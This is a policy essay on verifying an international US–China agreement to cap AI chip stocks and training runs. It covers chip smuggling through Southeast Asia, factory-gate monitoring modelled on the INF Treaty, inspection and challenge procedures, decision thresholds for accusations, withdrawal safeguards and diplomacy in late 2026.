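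Trade documents alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million or about the price of 430 H100s, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Comparing two countries' totals exposed more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Paired reports would flag this gap automatically. Here, the receiving country's customs office had the fuller record.

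The Chinese government would find smuggled chips awkward to declare. Selling them is legal inside China, so owners don't risk prosecution there. But a declaration with serial numbers would let Nvidia look up who first bought each chip, and American prosecutors could then trace the chips from that buyer to the smugglers. Chinese companies that also do business in the United States could face sanctions for hardware they had truthfully reported. Beijing also may not know where all the chips are, since they can be sold in small lots to many buyers. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips.

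Suppose 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are in China and Beijing declares every one. American officials who believe the central estimate would conclude that another 370,000 are missing. That is 100 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> and one under 10<sup>27</sup>. Beijing could not prove that these additional chips do not exist. If Beijing instead declared no smuggled chips, Washington could not prove that there were any without finding them.

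The United States could partly solve this problem by promising not to prosecute anyone based on declared serial numbers. The promise would have to cover only past smuggling, or companies would keep smuggling and declare the chips later. Alternatively, China could declare the smuggled chips by model and site, and show the serial numbers only to an inspecting body that does not pass them on. But Washington would then lose its best way of tracing the smuggling routes, which it would still want to close. It would also have to accept the smuggled chips as lawful stock under China's cap.

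Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company mentioned earlier, illustrates how hard it is to settle even one suspected gap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia later catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s, or 30 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

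On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which bars them from buying American technology without a licence. One of the six is Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the American inquiry began in 2024 and that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025.

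The Entity List stops future purchases but does not locate chips that have already been shipped. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that Megaspeed's entry also lacks a footnote that extends such bans to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that other American rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and the Commerce Department agrees.

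These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Washington had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek and CXMT, to avoid tension with Beijing. The list is poor evidence of who has smuggled chips, because a company's absence from it may reflect diplomacy.

### Monitors at the factory gate

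The INF Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each monitor one of the other's factories from a post outside it. The American post was at the Votkinsk missile plant, and the Soviet post was beside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Each side could keep up to 30 people at its post. The Americans could check large vehicles, X-ray missile containers and have a few containers opened each year. They did not enter the production halls, so the plant could keep its manufacturing methods secret.

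Monitors at a chip-packaging plant could record the serial numbers of chips as they left in sealed trays. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year, that would be about 4,100 chips a day. Inspectors would then no longer need to estimate how many dies survived packaging.

Monitors at Votkinsk could ignore small vehicles because a missile would not fit in one. But 3,700 bare chips would fit in a van, so monitors at a chip plant would have to scan everything that left. A state could also divert dies before they reached the monitored plant and package them elsewhere. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies the size of those in the Ascend 950, and each Ascend 950 needs two. If half the dies work, one carrier of 25 wafers would supply chips equal to about 450 H100s. Eight carriers would amount to a significant quantity under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. The die factories would therefore need monitors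 too, and because those factories also make phone chips, the monitors would have to distinguish AI chip wafers from phone chip wafers.

Reciprocity would be harder than it was in 1987. American inspectors at a Chinese packaging plant would see a large part of China's supply, but Chinese inspectors at TSMC's Arizona factory would see only a fraction of America's. The nearest equivalent to the Chinese plant is in Taiwan, which would not want inspectors from Beijing inside its most valuable company. Beijing would also not sign a document that treated Taiwan as a state.

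The IAEA has worked around a similar problem. It recognised Beijing as China's only government in 1971, but its inspectors have continued to visit Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States. A neutral inspecting body could do the same at TSMC and give Beijing only production totals. That would require Beijing to trust the body more than Scher and colleagues expect.

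### Counting memory stacks or lithography machines

Inspectors could instead count a part that every AI chip needs. High-bandwidth memory is a candidate because it limits Chinese production and few companies make it, but the Ascend 950PR does not appear to use it. By Epoch AI's figures, a perfect count of high-bandwidth memory stacks in 2026 would miss half of Huawei's chips and 43% of its computing power.

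The count would also need an opening balance. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the export controls of December 2024. If a declaration left out a million of them, and 80% of chips survived packaging, Huawei could make 100,000 extra 910Cs, equal to 79,000 H100s or 21 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled stacks from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung memory distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

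Lithography machines are easier to find than memory, since each is the size of a room and needs regular service. Counting extreme-ultraviolet machines would help Beijing check TSMC, but it wouldn't help Washington check China, which has to print its advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines. Inspectors could count those too, but the same machines also make chips for phones and cars. SMIC's advanced lines could produce at most tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Even 20 million dies would make 10 million chips, almost seven times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. This ceiling is too high to be useful unless inspectors know what the machines are printing.

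### Monitoring production under the draft treaty

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors at every stage described earlier, from memory and dies to finished servers. This would close the gaps left by checking only a gate or a single part. But Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips largely by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which designers can do without, as the 950PR shows. A definition based on TPP would be safer, since the 950PR has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 whatever memory it uses.

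The article also offers China something in return. Sales of AI chips between treaty members would have a presumption of approval, while other states could not buy them. China could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips for monitored data centres, which would give its companies less reason to smuggle. Sales of chipmaking machines would have no such presumption, because a state could use them to build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty. Washington would have to reverse most of its export controls on chips, and Beijing would have to depend on a supplier that could cut it off later.

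Recent sales of Nvidia's H200 suggest that both governments would hesitate. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 of the chips but had received none. Washington required buyers to show that they had security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. Beijing feared tampering because the chips had to pass through the United States, and it also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It later let a few companies buy limited numbers.

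If monitoring proved impossible, a halt to AI chip production would be easier to verify, since inspectors would only have to confirm that no factory was making the chips. But a halt would preserve the United States' present lead in chips by preventing China from catching up through production, so Beijing would probably demand cuts to the American stock.

### Unequal but reciprocal access

Each side lacks different information about the other, so they could trade different kinds of access. The United States would get monitors at Chinese die and packaging plants, while China would get sales records from American designers, inspections of large American data centres, and a verified limit on government chips. The INF Treaty applied the same rules to both sides even though the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

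The parties would have to decide whether each country may leave the same percentage of its chips unexplained or the same number. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, a 1% tolerance would let the United States leave about 39 significant quantities unaccounted for, and China about 5. If each could instead leave an equal number unexplained, such as 20,000 H100-equivalents, American records would have to be accurate to about 0.14%. China has the better argument for an equal number, because a significant quantity is the same number of chips in either country. But American companies would bear most of the cost of the extra precision and would ask Washington to refuse.

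Some in Washington may also see little need to make concessions for an agreement. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead, partly because leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones. If officials accepted this, they would have less reason to let inspectors into American data centres. But the argument depends on estimates of China's chip stock that only better access could confirm.

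Beijing's main reason to refuse factory monitors is that they would learn which foreign machines, materials and parts Chinese plants cannot replace. Washington could use that information to choose its next export controls. A bill before Congress in 2026, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict the deep-ultraviolet machines that Chinese factories use. The agreement could forbid using inspection data for export controls, but Beijing would find it hard to prove a breach, since American officials could say they had learned the same facts from intelligence or the machines' suppliers.

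## Acting on a discrepancy, and the trust this takes

In the yearly account worked through earlier, 11,000 chips were still missing after inspectors had recounted dies and traced late shipments. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that is about three significant quantities, enough to finish a forbidden run in 30 days. An innocent cause is still quite possible, because companies lose track of equipment. The other parties therefore need a way to respond seriously to the gap without assuming from the start that the state is cheating.

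### From a question to an accusation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for several of the steps. For the 11,000 chips, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Inspectors recheck the records. They compare serial numbers with suppliers' lists and look for chips in transit on the closing date.
2. They ask for an explanation. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this step is modelled, allows ten.
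3. They visit again. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest a focused investigation of the doubtful sites or companies, at a cost that would be impractical for a whole country. Inspectors could read every serial number at the sites that last held the missing chips.
4. They demand access elsewhere, through a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host has 24 hours to open it. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state must accept up to 20 such inspections a year.
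5. The parties declare non-compliance. They can then impose more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

Many cases would stop between the third and fifth steps, with no proof either way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose partial penalties for these, because a state could otherwise commit several ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. Under an agreement with a cap, one such penalty could be to keep counting the missing 11,000 chips against the state's allowance until someone finds them. An honest state would lose a little capacity, while a dishonest one would have to give up a declared chip for every hidden one.

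### Who decides, and how long it takes

At the IAEA, inspectors report to the director general, who can take a case to a board of 35 member states. The board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote and report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The board reported Syria in 2011 by a vote of 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, but the Council did nothing because Russia and China objected. The agency has requested a special inspection only twice, in Romania, whose new government invited the inspection, and in North Korea, which refused.

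The United States and the Soviet Union had no judge to rule on arms control complaints. From 1972 they discussed complaints in a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year, and later treaties set up similar bodies. When the two sides disagreed, each decided for itself what to do, but the commissions could clear up misunderstandings. In 1973, for instance, the United States saw what looked like extra missile silos, which SALT I prohibited. The Soviet Union replied that they were launch-control posts, and by 1977 the United States had enough intelligence to agree.

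Neither system was fast. The last column of the table shows how many runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations a state could finish with 3,700 hidden H100s in the same time.

| Case | First sign | Outcome | Time | Forbidden runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Its first report, May 1992 | IAEA board found non-compliance, April 1993 | 11 months | 3 |
| Iran's secret enrichment | Opposition group's announcement, August 2002 | Board reported Iran to the Security Council, February 2006 | 3.5 years | 14 |
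| Syria's suspected reactor | American briefing, April 2008 | Board found non-compliance, June 2011 | 3 years | 12 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Satellite images, 1983 | Soviet Union admitted the violation, 1989 | 6 years | 24 |
| Russian 9M729 missile | American complaint, 2013 | United States left the INF Treaty, 2019 | 6 years | 24 |

Delay did less harm in the nuclear cases because a plant takes years to build, and others can bomb it or persuade the state to dismantle it, as the Soviet Union dismantled its radar. A finished AI model can't be dismantled in the same way, because its owner can copy it.

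How fast the procedure must be depends on the limit and the number of missing chips. The 11,000 chips would need more than eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so under that limit even the IAEA's pace might be fast enough. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, access within two weeks would interrupt the run about halfway if the state started training on the day of the alarm. With 35,000 missing chips, the run would take nine and a half days, so inspectors would have to demand access while still waiting for the state's explanation. An annual count might not reveal the loss until months after the run had ended.

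In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council makes the decisions. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself, just as it could block a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state had requested one by 2025, partly because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

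A similar rule for chips might let each side demand five inspections a year without the other's consent. Scher and colleagues accept a weaker rule because they expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence and act on their own judgement. That expectation is probably realistic, but the weaker rule makes the scheme more like the commissions than the IAEA. A commission also works only while both sides attend. The one for New START last met in October 2021. Russia called off the next meeting in November 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

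### How sure to be before accusing

The statistical alarm described earlier can be made more or less sensitive, but no setting avoids both false accusations and missed violations. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States has since twice suspected violations that did not exist. In 1998, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, although IAEA inspectors had reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

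A simple rule shows how the two risks trade off. Let p be the chance that the state is cheating, C<sub>f</sub> the cost of acting against an honest state and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of letting a violation pass. Acting costs (1 − p) × C<sub>f</sub> on average, and doing nothing costs p × C<sub>m</sub>. Acting is better when

p > C<sub>f</sub> / (C<sub>f</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>)

The table applies this with invented costs, setting the cost of a missed violation at 100.

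| Step | Cost if the state is honest | Worth taking when the chance of cheating exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for records | 1 | 1% |
| Inspecting a suspected site | 10 | 9% |
| Publicly declaring non-compliance | 300 | 75% |
| Military action | 1,900 | 95% |

An agreement can set a low threshold for flagging discrepancies as long as a flag leads only to questions and visits, because such minor steps need little evidence. If questions are frequent and routine, countries also stop taking them as insults.

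The result depends heavily on the loss assigned to a missed violation. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. If the loss is set at 10,000 instead of 100, public accusation becomes worthwhile at a 3% probability of a violation and military action at 16%. A government that held this view would be ready to attack even when there was probably no violation. However, the calculation leaves out retaliation. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, which also increases the potential harm from a false accusation.

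### What independent evidence adds

Suppose that of 1,000 yearly accounts, 50 come from states that have diverted 48,000 chips and 950 from honest states. The alarm goes off for 45 of the 50 and for about 48 (5%) of the 950. About half of the alarms are therefore false, so an alarm alone justifies an inspection but not an accusation.

Suppose that credible reports from insiders exist in 30% of cheating cases and 2% of honest ones. About 14 cheats and one honest state would have both an alarm and a report, so a state with both has a 93% chance of being a cheat. If the cheats had taken only 3,700 chips each, the chance of cheating after an alarm alone would be 8%, because so small a loss rarely triggers one. A report as well would raise it to 56%, which is a good reason to search a building.

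The absence of a report is much less reassuring. With the larger diversion, it would lower the chance only from 49% to 40%, and by less in a country where people are afraid to talk. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

To lower this risk, the draft treaty would void any contract that forbids employees to report violations, count retaliation as a violation, and require states to offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider payments to informants, but note that governments might see these as bribing their citizens to defect. The IAEA has no comparable protection for its sources.

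Checks on what declared chips compute can also help explain a discrepancy. They do not cover the missing chips, but if they found 100,000 undocumented chip-hours at a data centre in the same month, carelessness would be a less convincing explanation. A newly released model that none of the state's declared training runs could have produced would be even stronger evidence against carelessness.

The evidence from these signs can be multiplied in this way only if the signs are independent. An intelligence agency may hear a rumour from an informant, then read the same rumour in a foreign agency's report and count it twice. Before the Iraq war, much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, who had made up his account.

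Governments also hesitate to show their evidence. For several years the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile but did not publicly name it, partly to protect its sources. Russia said it did not know which missile the United States meant. By the time Washington named the 9M729 in late 2017, neither side was likely to back down. It would help if the parties to a chip agreement decided in advance the minimum information an accuser must hand over, such as an address or a list of serial numbers.

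### What the parties still have to trust

A ledger replaces the need to believe the other government's promise with the need to believe that several companies' records would be hard to falsify together, that inspectors report what they find, and that the other government will let them in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states can probably verify many AI agreements, but only with strong political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. They add that strong verification is crucial whether the parties begin with trust or distrust.

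The country being inspected may also distrust the inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced their organisation by the end of that year. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese inspectors to work for their own governments, so each host would have to assume from the start that the inspectors were gathering intelligence, and limit what they could see.

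The accused state also has to believe that a truthful answer will end the matter. If Washington treated Beijing's admission that it had scrapped 4,000 chips without proper records as proof of a larger fraud, Beijing would do better to forge the records. The case of the launch-control posts is encouraging because the United States accepted an explanation it had first doubted.

### Leaving the agreement

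Even a state that has passed every inspection can withdraw, and it keeps its chips when it does. A state with two million H100s could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 17 days if it could run them as one machine. The other states would at least know from the ledger how many chips it had on the last day of inspections.

The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the departing state would have to ship its large clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, to a place approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. Afterwards it could still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to strikes on data centres. Whoever took such action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

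Scher and colleagues admit that these barriers are hard to enforce and cite North Korea as an example. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the notice period remained and withdrew. A government planning a breakout would have little reason to spend a year surrendering its chips first.

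They therefore list stronger measures, which their draft leaves out:

- *Mutual kill switches.* American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's large clusters that could shut them down permanently.
- *Shared licences.* New chips would stop working unless several governments kept approving them.
- *Foreign hosting.* Important data centres would stand in third countries, which could seize them.

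Licences would have to be short, because with a 30-day licence, 100,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after their government had left the agreement. Keeping them below 10<sup>25</sup> would require licences that expire within three days. All three measures also give a rival control over computers that banks and hospitals use, and a government might fear a shutdown during a crisis over Taiwan more than it fears a breakout. A government with the chips in its own laboratories might also manage to remove the switch or the lock. Foreign hosting avoids that problem, but Washington and Beijing would each have to accept a host that the other could not pressure.

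### A gradual start

Because neither government would accept all this at once, Scher and colleagues sketch a path starting with voluntary steps, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two leaders would issue a joint declaration, possibly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Their governments would start tracking chips and publish limited figures. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. After that they would test ways of checking chip use and negotiate the limits.

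For a chip ledger, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What each side provides | What both sides learn |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary totals | Number of chips of each model | Whether they define a chip the same way |
| Confidential exchange | Sites, capacities and some sales records | Where the records contradict their own estimates |
| Trial inspections | Access to a few volunteer data centres and one packaging plant | How often honest operators make mistakes |
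| Binding limits | Full declarations and inspections | Whether the other side complies |

The trial inspections would be especially useful for reducing false alarms. The earlier alarm threshold of 27,000 chips was based on an assumed combined error of 16,400. If the true error were 30,000, an honest state would set off the alarm in almost one year out of five. The parties should measure the error during the trials, while a gap carries no penalty.

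Trial inspections have a good precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, Thomas Cochran's organisation, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 American and Soviet government scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit such tests.

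The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes similar proposals in a 2026 report with 23 recommendations for American policy. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes of verification technology, open testbeds for AI hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the United States to prepare verification measures jointly with China and, in case China refuses, wants American intelligence agencies to learn to monitor foreign computing power without China's help. IFP chose steps that would be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small.

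The same report asks Congress to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking machines to give the United States more time and leverage. Beijing could reasonably ask why it should open its factories to a government that is trying to hold them back.

A slow start also makes inspection harder, because inspectors may have to search for every chip sold before production monitoring begins. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026 would be about 220 million two years later.

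### The state of diplomacy at the end of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. IFP found some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating their own research, but thought the danger and the remedy were harder to assess. IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and steer computing power elsewhere when a company crossed one. Counting chips would only support this approach, because it limits how chips are used.

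Governments have moved more slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in command and alerting each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026) noted that Bessent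 did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of the topics made public so far involves declaring chips or limiting training, but the incident channel could still be where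 one side first asks the other about a suspicious data centre.

### Agreement now, later or not at all

The same uncertainty that led Scher and colleagues to propose a low training limit also leads them to argue for an agreement before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues think governments probably have no large secret data centres yet, but will have more reason to build them as AI becomes more powerful. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

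ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown by American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. The gap is this small partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, for example by training on their answers. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from them. If so, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an international agreement.

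The two positions are partly about different things. A lead of a year or so might allow longer safety tests or a modest cut in computing power, neither of which requires a Chinese ledger. It could not allow the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. The ChinaTalk argument is also weaker if American companies stop rivals from copying their models, because Chinese developers would then depend less on new American releases.

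Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a third position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He still wants to slow down, through legislation that requires outside evaluators inside companies and sets speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also supports coordination with China, provided the United States keeps its export controls. His company would have to obey such a law, but it would lose a great deal under a halt. If his speed limits ever applied to China as well, each side would need a way to check the other's large clusters, and a chip ledger would be one place to begin.

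Chinese leaders speak more warmly of international cooperation than Trump does. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the United States to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and he has promoted open-source models for developing countries. An agreement that froze the American lead in chips would be hard to reconcile with that message.

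At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in asking governments to register AI training runs above a certain size. But the Chinese government has been cautious about inspections. While negotiating the nuclear test ban treaty in the 1990s, China opposed using other countries' intelligence to trigger inspections and wanted each one to need a two-thirds vote. The final text requires the approval of 30 of 51 council members. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Talks about chips, most of which come from Taiwan, could stop for the same reason.
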